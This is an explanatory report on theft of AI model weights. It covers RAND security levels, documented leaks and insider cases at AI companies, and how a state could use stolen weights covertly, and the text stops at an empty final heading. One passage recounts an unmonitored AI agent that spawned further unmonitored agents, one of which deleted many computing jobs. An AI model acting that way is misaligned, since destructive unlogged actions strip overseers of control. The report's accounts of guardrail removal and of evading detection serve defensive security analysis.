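# Why an AI developer might never learn that its model weights were stolen

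## What is weight theft, and why does nothing go missing?

Weight theft is the copying of an AI model's weights without the owner's permission, either by an intruder who breaks into the owner's systems or an insider who already has access. Weights are the numbers a model acquires during training. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, the security researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav describe them as one very long series of numbers, often millions or billions and sometimes trillions, that represent everything the model has learned from its data. Anyone who has those numbers and enough suitable computers can run the model.

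Copying a file does not change it, so after a theft the developer still has the weights, the model keeps answering customers, and no error message reveals the second copy. SecurityWeek notes that advanced intruders can take the weights without altering the original, so thieves could misuse a stolen model without anyone knowing. A developer can therefore lose exclusive control of its most valuable asset and have no reason to investigate. Whether anything later reveals the theft, and what a developer or government should conclude if nothing does, depends on how the weights are copied, who copies them and what they do with the copy.

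### What a thief gets, and where the copies sit

A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, led by Nevo, focused on weights because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, training data and better training methods. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief avoids the training costs and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but RAND judged that developers would find this harder to protect than the weights, and that a thief might infer it from the weights' structure.

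The developer also can't see what a thief does with a stolen copy, because its monitoring of requests doesn't cover a copy that someone else runs privately. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that this monitoring stops mattering once someone runs the model independently, and that a little further training can remove the model's built-in guardrails.

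A model in commercial service exists in many copies. The training cluster saves versions as it runs, and engineers keep backups. Every group of inference servers, the machines that answer users, has to load the weights, and cloud companies that offer the model to their own customers run it too. Anthropic offered its model Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its risk report of February 2026. Versions of Claude for US national security work ran on two further Amazon clouds, one for secret and one for top secret material. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, but expected this to become less common.

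A thief needs only one of these copies, so RAND's catalogue of attack methods includes targeting an additional, less secure copy instead of the well-guarded one. Developers try to limit the number of copies. Anthropic, for example, stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its own perimeter and lets only approved devices log in to systems that contain the weights.

### Copied weights, distillation, leaked recipes and unauthorised use

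People use "model theft" for at least four different events, and only the copying of weights gives the taker the model itself.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. The taker sends the original many prompts and trains on the replies, while the original's weights stay where they are. The result is a different model, with its own weights and some of the original's abilities. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024, partly by using proxy services to get round geographic restrictions. Distillation leaves a trail because every request passes through servers run by the developer or one of its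 partners. RAND's study counts distillation among its attack methods because it covers "mimicry" of weights as well as copying. This report treats distillation separately from copying because the two leave such different evidence.

A recipe is the set of methods, code and know-how that goes into training a model. Thiergart pointed out that an important algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code, and RAND observed that an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. Many more employees need to know these secrets than need to read the weights. A rival with a leaked recipe still has to find the computers and data and train its own weights.

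Unauthorised use of a hosted model is the mildest of the four. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that software uses to send requests to a model. The key gave them about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had only a connection to the model and never reached its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off. It did so within 90 minutes of learning about the access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of the same name.

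These categories can overlap. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that the worst plausible use of the contractors' key was distillation. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing weights comparatively more attractive. If that is right, blocking distillation pushes determined actors from the route that leaves the most evidence towards one that may leave none.

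### RAND's levels, and where developers say they stand

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from the RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", each including all the capabilities of the one below. It has five matching security levels, and a developer at a given level should be able to hold off attacks in the category with the same number.

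| Level | Attackers that a developer at this level should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by states with strong cyber forces |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

To work out what each security level requires, the RAND team listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting outdated software to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. Experts helped to score how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. If a method scored above 1, the matching security level had to include a defence against it. Eight methods scored 1 for the three lower categories but higher for at least one of the two state categories, so a developer can be well defended against criminals and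 still be vulnerable to a government. The experts agreed much less about state attackers than about the others, so the scores for state attackers are the least certain.

In May 2025 Thiergart, who helps run a task force on reaching level 5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. Little had changed by December 4, 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

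That objection to the exact grade is fair, but it makes little difference to the question of state theft, because Anthropic concedes the point in its own documents. In its February 2026 report, the company claims protection against most non-state attackers but excludes three groups: state programmes that target it specifically, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request it for a limited time. Read literally, it could cover many people, perhaps including technicians at cloud partners. (Anthropic's name for this standard, ASL-3, comes from the company's own policy and does not mean RAND's level 3.) In its August report, Anthropic kept the exclusions and added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar. OpenAI has been less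 specific. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it treats the protection of its technology as a matter of national importance. The statement does not mention a security level.

By early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen its frontier weights. RAND counted one leading model, or arguably two, that had irreversibly leaked by 2024, and press coverage made those leaks common knowledge. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

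### Signals during a theft and signals after it

A developer can discover a theft in two ways. The first is through evidence of the intrusion, such as a login at an odd hour, an unfamiliar program, or a large transfer to an unknown address. This evidence is in the developer's own systems, or its partners', and lasts as long as somebody keeps the logs. If an alarm goes off early enough, the developer can stop the copying. The second way is through what happens to the copy afterwards, when it is too late to prevent the theft.

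Defenders have some advantages at the first stage. Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND counted their size as an advantage because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and automatically searches its logs for anomalies. These measures might well stop or expose an attacker of ordinary skill.

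A skilled intruder can avoid most of the alarms. States collect zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor does not know about and has not patched. An intruder with a stolen but valid credential looks much like an employee at work. Nevo's example of a patient intrusion is the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The intruders hid a backdoor in software updates that 18,000 organisations downloaded, then hand-picked more than 200 of those organisations, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity firm FireEye. Their malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting its operators. By later estimates, they had about 14 months of undetected access, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that outsiders still do not fully know what they copied. Defenders did eventually discover this operation. Figures for how long intruders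 stay hidden are probably too low, because they include only intrusions that somebody found.

Insiders may not need to break through any security to steal the weights. Nevo imagines a developer that lets 50 employees read the weights in full and is 98 per cent sure that each one is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.36, so there are nearly two chances in three that at least one leaks the weights. This calculation assumes that the employees act independently, and it treats the employer's 2 per cent doubt about each one as a 2 per cent chance of theft. It therefore works better as a warning against giving many people access than as an estimate of the risk. The concern about insiders is still real. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, and Constantin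 reports that the company has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff.

Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company found out because the jobs had vanished. It believes the agent made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. If the agent had only read or copied files, nothing would have vanished, and perhaps nobody would have investigated.

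Against a capable state, then, the developer relies largely on the second chance to discover the theft. A rival might release a model that behaves suspiciously like the original. That model might carry a fingerprint, a feature that training left by accident, or respond to a mark that the developer deliberately hid in the original. A defector or an intelligence service might reveal the theft, or the thief might make a mistake. Nearly all of these depend on other people's choices, especially the thief's, and the developer may wait years for any of them.

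### Why weights are not like passwords

The delay matters more because a developer cannot cancel stolen weights. By contrast, a company that suspects a password was stolen can change it the same day, without proof. The old password then becomes useless because it only worked on the company's own servers. Anthropic could deal with the contractors' API key in 90 minutes for the same reason.

A stolen copy of the weights does not depend on the developer's servers. The developer can retrain its model, replace it or withdraw it from sale, and the copy will still run as before on a machine whose location the developer does not know. Someone who suspects that a password has been stolen can change it in a few minutes, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. No similarly quick step would undo a theft of weights, so a developer with only a suspicion has to estimate how likely the theft is and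 decide how much to spend responding to it.

Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would lose its value as soon as the next generation appeared. Nevo said it depends on the thief's purpose. In a race between countries, an old model does lose value, although a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. For someone who wants to use a model to do something terrible, the stolen model is just as useful after the original company builds a better one.

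## How did the known leaks and insider thefts at AI companies come to light?

Eight cases since 2022 are documented well enough to compare. Only three involved model weights: NovelAI's in 2022, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Each time, somebody put the files on the open internet, so the developer hardly needed to detect the leak. In the other five, people took code, documents or conversations, used a hosted model without permission, or stand accused of doing so. Those cases came to light in more varied ways, and one took a year and a half to do so.

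### Weights that somebody published

NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, launched its image generator in early October 2022. Within days, people were passing the model's weights and much of the company's source code directly to one another as a torrent, and links to it spread on the anonymous message board 4chan. NovelAI told its users that it had learned on October 6 of a breach of its repositories, including its account on the code-hosting service GitHub, but it did not name an intruder.

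Meta announced its language model LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, so leaking them didn't require a break-in. On March 3, a torrent of the weights appeared on 4chan. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and that it would keep sharing models with researchers. The leaked files were not publicly traced to any one recipient. An unmarked copy doesn't show who shared it, so a developer that wants to know has to mark each recipient's copy beforehand.

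A leak from Mistral, a French developer, came to light after someone posted the model publicly. VentureBeat reported that on or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and that a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users who tested it were impressed. On one benchmark it was second only to GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Users soon suspected that the model was Mistral's because the post gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models. One machine-learning scientist wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a version whose weights are stored less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early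 customer had leaked a quantized copy of an old model, which Mistral had watermarked.

Mensch's statement did not explain how Mistral had traced the leak to that employee. Mistral may have used the watermark, but a short customer list might have been enough, since the company had made the model to start work with "a few selected customers". Mensch said the model's main training finished on the day Mistral 7B was released, in late September 2023, so the customer could have held the weights for up to four months before the leak. An employee who made an extra copy in that time presumably did so on the customer's machines, where Mistral had no logs to check.

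Each of these copies was stored outside the kind of guarded cluster where a frontier developer trains its models, which fits RAND's warning that a thief can target an additional, less secure copy. The leakers also wanted other people to have the model. If they had kept the files to themselves, Meta and Mistral would have had little reason to suspect anything, and NovelAI would have had only its repository records as evidence.

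### Nineteen months of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the systems that let thousands of chips train a model together. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the charges against him cover technology used to train models (designs for Google's own AI chips, the software that coordinates those chips, and a custom network card) but do not mention model weights.

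In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered him a job as chief technology officer. On May 21 he uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal Google account, according to The Wire China's coverage of the trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) cited more than 500 confidential files uploaded between that day and May 2, 2023. Prosecutors later put the total at over 1,200 documents and more than 14,000 pages.

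Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes program on his laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. A member of Google's security team testified that this stripped out details, such as the author's name and the original folder, that the company's monitoring software used to flag suspicious transfers. The volume of data also helped him. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, or roughly 3.5 billion over the 19 months before Google discovered the theft. Ding's documents would be about one event in three million. Still, uploading 129 files to a personal account in a single day is conspicuous, and a rule that counted uploads could have caught it without reading any of the files.

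Google's systems also compared where employees swiped their badges with where their computers were, and a mismatch was supposed to raise an alert. When Ding went to China in late 2023 to raise money for his own company, Zhisuan, he left his badge with an intern and asked her to swipe it from time to time. The Wire China reports that Google failed to notice the discrepancy.

An alert finally led Google's security team to Ding in December 2023. On about December 2 he uploaded 66 more files, some of which contained information about Google employees, and the team worried that he planned to poach colleagues. On December 8 an investigator questioned him by video while he was in China. Ding said that he was not looking for another job and signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator did not know about the earlier uploads and closed the case.

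Three weeks later someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing on November 24. According to the slide behind him, he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing clusters of that size. The organiser published a write-up the day after the event. Nobody has publicly identified the person who tipped Google off. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour, locked his laptop the next morning, and searched his network activity history, where it found the uploads going back to May 2022.

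Google had therefore held the evidence for a year and a half. The same search on December 8 would presumably have found it, but the investigator was asking about 66 files and a possible job change. The tip gave Google a reason to look further back. If Ding had not appeared on stage, he might well have left on the one-way flight to Beijing he had booked for January 7, 2024.

A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 Ding was sentenced to 12 months minus one day (Business Today, *Ex-Google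 engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That makes the 19 months more worrying, because a more careful insider could have avoided the mistakes that gave Ding away. Model weights would have been harder to move inconspicuously through a personal account, though, because a frontier model takes up terabytes and the 14,000 pages of PDFs were tiny by comparison.

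### The allegations against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says that it caught an insider much faster. Its former engineer Xuechen Li was one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on training its model Grok. In its *Complaint* (2025), filed on August 28, 2025, xAI alleges that on July 25 Li copied confidential material from his work laptop to storage that he controlled. He received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares on the same day, resigned three days later, and had accepted a job at OpenAI.

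According to xAI, Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted his browser history and system logs. On August 1, his last day, he signed a certificate saying that he had returned everything. The company says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from security software meant to detect and prevent exfiltration. If that account is right, xAI found out 17 days after the copying and ten days after Li left. The software had recorded the transfer but had not stopped it, and deleting the logs on the laptop had not removed that record.

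xAI says that Li admitted the copying at two meetings and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. It also says that he changed the password of the most important account on the day the company confronted him, and later said he could not remember it. The complaint lists model weights among the things that xAI protects as trade secrets, but when it describes what Li took it speaks only of "cutting-edge AI technologies". At a hearing in September 2025 the allegation was that he had taken xAI's "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

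These remain allegations. On September 2, 2025, a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its material. The preliminary order did not settle whether he had stolen anything. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and the authorities told him that he was under criminal investigation, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's running commentary on the dispute. His lawyers have raised his constitutional right against self-incrimination, which complicates xAI's attempts to make him hand over devices and passwords. xAI also sued OpenAI separately, but the judge dismissed that case in February 2026 and dismissed xAI's amended claims in June.

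### Two breaches at OpenAI and one at Anthropic

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but the public learned of the breach only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. According to the Times, the executives had not disclosed it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI.

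OpenAI knew about the breach for about 15 months before outsiders did. In early 2024, even the most careful outside search for breaches at AI companies would have missed it. OpenAI's executives may have been right that a lone hacker was responsible, but outsiders could not test that judgement while it still mattered.

In OpenAI's next publicly known insider case, a hidden recorder turned up in an executive conference room in September 2026. Federal prosecutors allege that an engineer from a product team had hidden it inside toilet paper behind a television to record confidential conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The engineer, whom police arrested on October 9, has pleaded not guilty.

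OpenAI said that it had no indications that anyone had accessed model weights, TechSpot reported in October 2026. The statement is plausible, because a recorder in a meeting room would pick up plans and perhaps parts of a recipe. But it is based only on what OpenAI's investigators had found by then, and its reliability depends on which logs they could search. Ding's employer could in good faith have said the same about its chip designs in the autumn of 2023.

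The contractors' unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 also came out through an outside tip, even though their requests went to a service Anthropic controlled.

### What exposed each case

The delays below run from the taking, or the earliest date on which it could have happened, until the company noticed.

| Case | What the person took or used | Who did it | Delay | What exposed it |
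|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Weights of an image model, source code | Unidentified intruder | Unknown; files public within days of launch | Publication online |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights | Unidentified; Meta had given copies to researchers | About a week at most | Publication online |
| OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | Staff discussions of technology | Outside hacker | A few months at most; about 15 more before the public knew | A press report told the public; how OpenAI noticed is unclear |
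| Google, May 2022 to December 2023 | Chip designs and data-centre software | Linwei Ding, employee | 19 months | Outside tip |
| Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024 | Weights of an older model | A customer's employee | Unknown; four months at most | Publication online |
| xAI, July 2025 (alleged) | Code and other secrets | Xuechen Li, employee | 17 days | Review of security logs |
| Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Use of a hosted model | Contractors | About two weeks | Outside tip |
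| OpenAI's conference room, September 2026 (alleged) | Executives' conversations | An engineer, who pleads not guilty | Unclear | Discovery of the recorder |

Every known leak of weights came to light because the weights were published, and outsiders exposed both Ding and the contractors. Only xAI claims that its own monitoring discovered a theft, in a lawsuit where it has a strong incentive to present its security as good. Google's monitoring did raise an alert about Ding, but the company dropped the matter after one conversation.

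The short delays for weights are weak evidence that companies detect theft quickly. Meta found out within a week because someone posted LLaMA within a week. If that person had waited a year, Meta would probably have taken a year to find out, with the same security. The delays for Ding and Li are better evidence about detection, since both men are alleged or proven to have tried to hide what they were doing. Those delays differ by a factor of more than 30, and the cases differ in at least two ways. Google is a far larger company than xAI, with far more activity to monitor, and Li, by xAI's account, copied everything shortly before resigning, when an employer has most reason to check. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

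The table also leaves out every theft that nobody exposed, so it cannot show what share of thefts come to light.

### Has anyone recognised a stolen model in covert use?

Nobody in the eight cases discovered a theft by recognising a model that the thief was running privately or selling under another name. The closest case is Miqu, an unfamiliar model that strangers linked to Mistral within days, partly from the way it performed. But they had the files on their own computers, the model's name hinted at Mistral, and its prompt format matched Mistral's. The person who posted it had also made no serious effort to disguise it. Users would have had much less evidence if a company had renamed the model, given it some further training and offered it through a website.

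The other stolen secrets may never have been used, in which case there was no use for the companies to recognise. Prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that Ding had sent Google's files to anyone, or even that he had opened them after the upload. Li never started work at OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI anyway, with a named suspect, a date and an obvious beneficiary, but in February 2026 the judge found that it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI acquired or used any of its secrets. Beck Reed Riden argue that even a plaintiff with a stronger case would struggle, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a particular stolen file shaped a model.

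The same commentary does describe a case in a related industry where a product served as evidence. WeRide, a developer of self-driving cars, accused its former chief executive and a former head of hardware of taking its source code to a rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide showed driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. In 2019 a court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction. However, WeRide already knew which former employees and which company to suspect. If a stranger copied an AI developer's weights, the developer would first have to work out which product to suspect.

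## What could a state do with stolen weights without giving itself away?

A company that steals weights will usually want to build a product with them, which the victim can examine. A government doesn't need a product and can run the model on its own machines for its own staff, leaving outsiders nothing to compare with the original. There is no confirmed case to study, so predictions about how a state would use a stolen frontier model have to be based on what it would gain from each use and how governments have kept similar secrets.

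### Uses that stay inside the government

The simplest use is to let officials run the model, for example to summarise intercepted messages or look for flaws in foreign software. This need not cost much. If a thousand analysts each used a million tokens a day, the state would pay $5,000 a day at half a cent per thousand tokens, the figure Nevo gave in the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. The newest models may cost more to run, and a government would lack a big provider's economies of scale. But a large intelligence service could afford even a hundred times that price, about $180 million a year.

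Analysis of this kind gives outsiders almost nothing to notice. Victims of cyber operations may see attacks getting faster or cleverer, but they could not infer much from that because free models are already good at this work. One is GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, it turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

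A state could also give the stolen model to its own AI researchers as an assistant. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a thief would learn little from the weights beyond the model's architecture, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents that the thief could extract. Banerjee sees more value in using the model, especially if the developer has not yet released it. If a company privately used a model that made its AI research five times faster, a thief running the same model might get a similar boost. The post is a quickly written list of motives and offers arguments but no data.

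The factor of five is only an illustration, and the thief would probably gain less, because AI research needs chips to run experiments as well as ideas. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A Chinese laboratory with a stolen assistant might think of experiments much faster than it could run them.

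The state could also train its own model on the stolen model's outputs. Unlike ordinary distillation, this sends no requests through the developer's servers. The state could generate as much training text as its computers allow, and could record details that developers often hide from customers, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. The new model would have different weights from the original. If the state released it, outsiders could test it for signs that it was trained on the original's outputs, but a positive result might only mean that those outputs came from the original's public service.

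Fourth, a state could study the model for weaknesses. Someone attacking a hosted model has to try many prompts that fail, and each failure gives the developer a chance to notice. With a private copy, a state could test prompts on its own computers and send the developer's service only the ones that work. This advantage lasts as long as the developer's customers still use the stolen version or a closely related one.

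### Would selling or releasing the model expose the thief?

Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts that they are worth that much when free models are only a couple of months behind. A sale would also reveal the theft to foreign officials and engineers whom the seller does not control.

Selling public access to the model looks even less attractive. In Banerjee's example, Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the scale. A stolen model might sell well for a while if its developer had not yet released it, but the developer could then release it at a lower price.

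Publishing the weights would earn no money, though it could damage the developer's business or satisfy someone who believes that all AI should be open. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish them because of the diplomatic consequences if the world knew what it had stolen. Banerjee writes that if a state published or sold access to a stolen model, the developer "could easily figure out" that the model was its own. The developer could, for example, train the model in advance to react to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on the suspected copy.

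That claim is strongest for published weights. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the origin of Miqu within days, and a developer with the complete file can examine it for as long as it needs. But recognising the model does not identify the thief. Nobody publicly traced the LLaMA leak to a particular recipient, and a state could post a file on 4chan as anonymously as anyone else. The risk to the state is more indirect. Once the developer knows about the theft, it has a reason to search its old logs, as Google searched Linwei Ding's after an outside tip.

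With a paid service, by contrast, the developer can see who the operator is but not which model it runs. The developer has to think of testing that particular service, and the passphrase works only if the developer planted it before the theft. The operator can also filter incoming prompts or train the model further, which may weaken the reaction to the passphrase. "Easily" is therefore too optimistic for a disguised service. The claim also doesn't apply to a state that keeps the model to itself, as it would in the use that Banerjee considers most worthwhile.

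The table compares these options. The last two columns are inferences from how each use would work.

| Use | What the state gains | What an outsider could observe | Who has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it inside government | Analysis and cyber work with no guardrails and no monitoring by the developer | Almost nothing from analysis; perhaps better cyberattacks | The thieves and the technicians who run it; analysts may believe it is home-grown |
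| Speeding up AI research | A better research assistant than local developers can build | Domestic models that improve faster than expected | The laboratory's managers and probably its senior researchers |
| Training a home-grown model on its outputs | A model the state can release under its own name | The new model's answers, which may resemble the original's | The team that generates the training text; perhaps not the team that uses it |
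| Studying it for weaknesses | Reliable ways past the original's guardrails | Attacks on the original that succeed with few failed attempts | A small technical team |
| Selling it to another state | Money or a favour | Nothing, until the buyer is careless | The buyer's officials and engineers too |
| Selling access to the public | Probably little revenue | The service, which anyone can test | The company's engineers and managers |
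| Publishing it | Damage to the developer's business | The weights themselves | A handful of people beforehand; afterwards everyone knows of the theft, though perhaps not the thief |

### Reasons to keep quiet, and what makes it hard

A state's best reason to keep a theft secret is the chance to steal the next model too. A developer that learns of a theft will look for the way in and close it. Banerjee notes that a thief might get only "one chance" for this reason, but would not be surprised if there were many, because security is hard. A state whose spies still have access can replace its stolen copy whenever the developer trains a better model, but it loses that access if anyone finds out. Much of what it had learned about the model's weaknesses would also stop being useful, since the developer could change or withdraw the version it sells.

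A state caught using stolen weights would also face political consequences. The United States prosecuted Ding over stolen chip designs and software, and it would probably react more strongly, perhaps with sanctions, to a government that had taken a frontier model.

The more a state does with a stolen model, the harder the work is to sustain in secret. A few hundred analysts need little computing power, and an outsider cannot tell from a data centre's electricity use which model it is running. A national research programme needs far more chips, and every chip that runs the stolen model is unavailable to the country's own developers. It also needs more people, most of whom could work with the model under a false name. But the engineers who load the weights and adapt the software would be hard to fool, and any one of them might later defect.

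Rapid progress might also attract attention, though perhaps less than one would expect. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long after a proprietary model each major open-weight release reached the same score. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Because the lag varies so much, a laboratory that used a stolen model to catch up by two months would not stand out. A country that had never trained a competitive model would attract more suspicion if it suddenly matched the best.

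### How Britain hid its reading of Enigma

Britain faced similar pressures on a much larger scale during the Second World War. Germany's armed forces, police and railways enciphered their radio messages with versions of a machine called Enigma. Polish mathematicians broke it in the 1930s and passed their methods to Britain and France as war approached. From early 1940, codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the German air force's main key almost continuously. In March 1944 they worked on more than 100,000 non-naval messages and solved the keys for over half, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history of both sides' codebreaking.

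Each time the Allies acted on a German message, they risked revealing that they had read it. Intelligence officers often attributed the information to "Boniface", an invented agent in German command offices. Commanders could use it only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a radio bearing on a transmitter, would explain how they knew. At sea, the Allies usually sent an aircraft to spot a submarine before anyone attacked it, so that the sighting would explain the attack.

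The Germans sometimes had reason to suspect that the Allies were reading their messages. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency, describes how the German navy noticed in August 1943 that Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat rendezvous over a period of days. That same month, an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. In March 1944, the Allies sank a submarine and a tanker at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean without a cover story, which caused a crisis over the cipher's security.

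The Germans had even stronger evidence from the start of the war, when they captured decrypted German messages from the Poles in 1939. They tightened the procedure for starting each message, increased the machine's plugged connections from six pairs to ten, and let the matter drop. The Polish officers they questioned later knew that Poland had read Enigma but not how, because the Poles had kept the details to a small group. German secrecy also meant that the navy apparently never learned of the Polish decrypts, and that the armed forces' high command never saw the agent's report from Washington.

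Historians disagree about how much the Germans suspected. Ratcliff describes repeated inquiries that cleared Enigma and blamed leaks on every other possible source, and Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, says the Germans did little about the 1943 warning. Meyer, who used captured documents as well as post-war interrogations, found that they did more. By 1944 the Germans were changing procedures, spreading traffic over more keys and forbidding users to send secret orders by Enigma. But they thought traitors were betraying the keys or the enemy had captured them, so they kept the machine. They also trusted a second cipher device, a teleprinter the Allies called Tunny, whose messages the Allies were also reading.

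Meyer's version is more worrying for an AI developer. The secret survived even though the victim was suspicious, because each clue had another plausible explanation and the victim's remedies addressed that explanation instead. A developer whose rival suddenly catches up can likewise blame distillation, a departing employee or the rival's own talent. It might then spend heavily on blocking distillation while an intruder keeps copying its weights.

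About 13,000 people worked at the main British and American codebreaking centres, yet the public did not learn what they had achieved until almost 30 years after the war. When a Polish book described the early successes in 1967, former German officers called it "wishful thinking". In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, who had led the German navy's own codebreaking service, wrote that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly, arguing in part that they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph. A French officer's 1973 book attracted little attention. Campbell's *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* recounts that F. W. Winterbotham then published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, breaking an oath of lifelong secrecy that he had himself administered to wartime recruits.

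Enigma is only one case, and an unusual one, because wartime discipline and those oaths helped to keep people silent. A state that stole weights would find secrecy easier in some ways. The Allies had to sink ships to benefit from what they read, whereas a ministry that analyses documents with a stolen model does nothing that the developer would notice. The thief would also lose less if discovered. A new German cipher machine would have shut the Allies out at once, but stolen weights go on working after the developer learns of the theft, so a state that wanted only one model could be careless without losing access to it.

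### Is theft worth the risk when free models are months behind?

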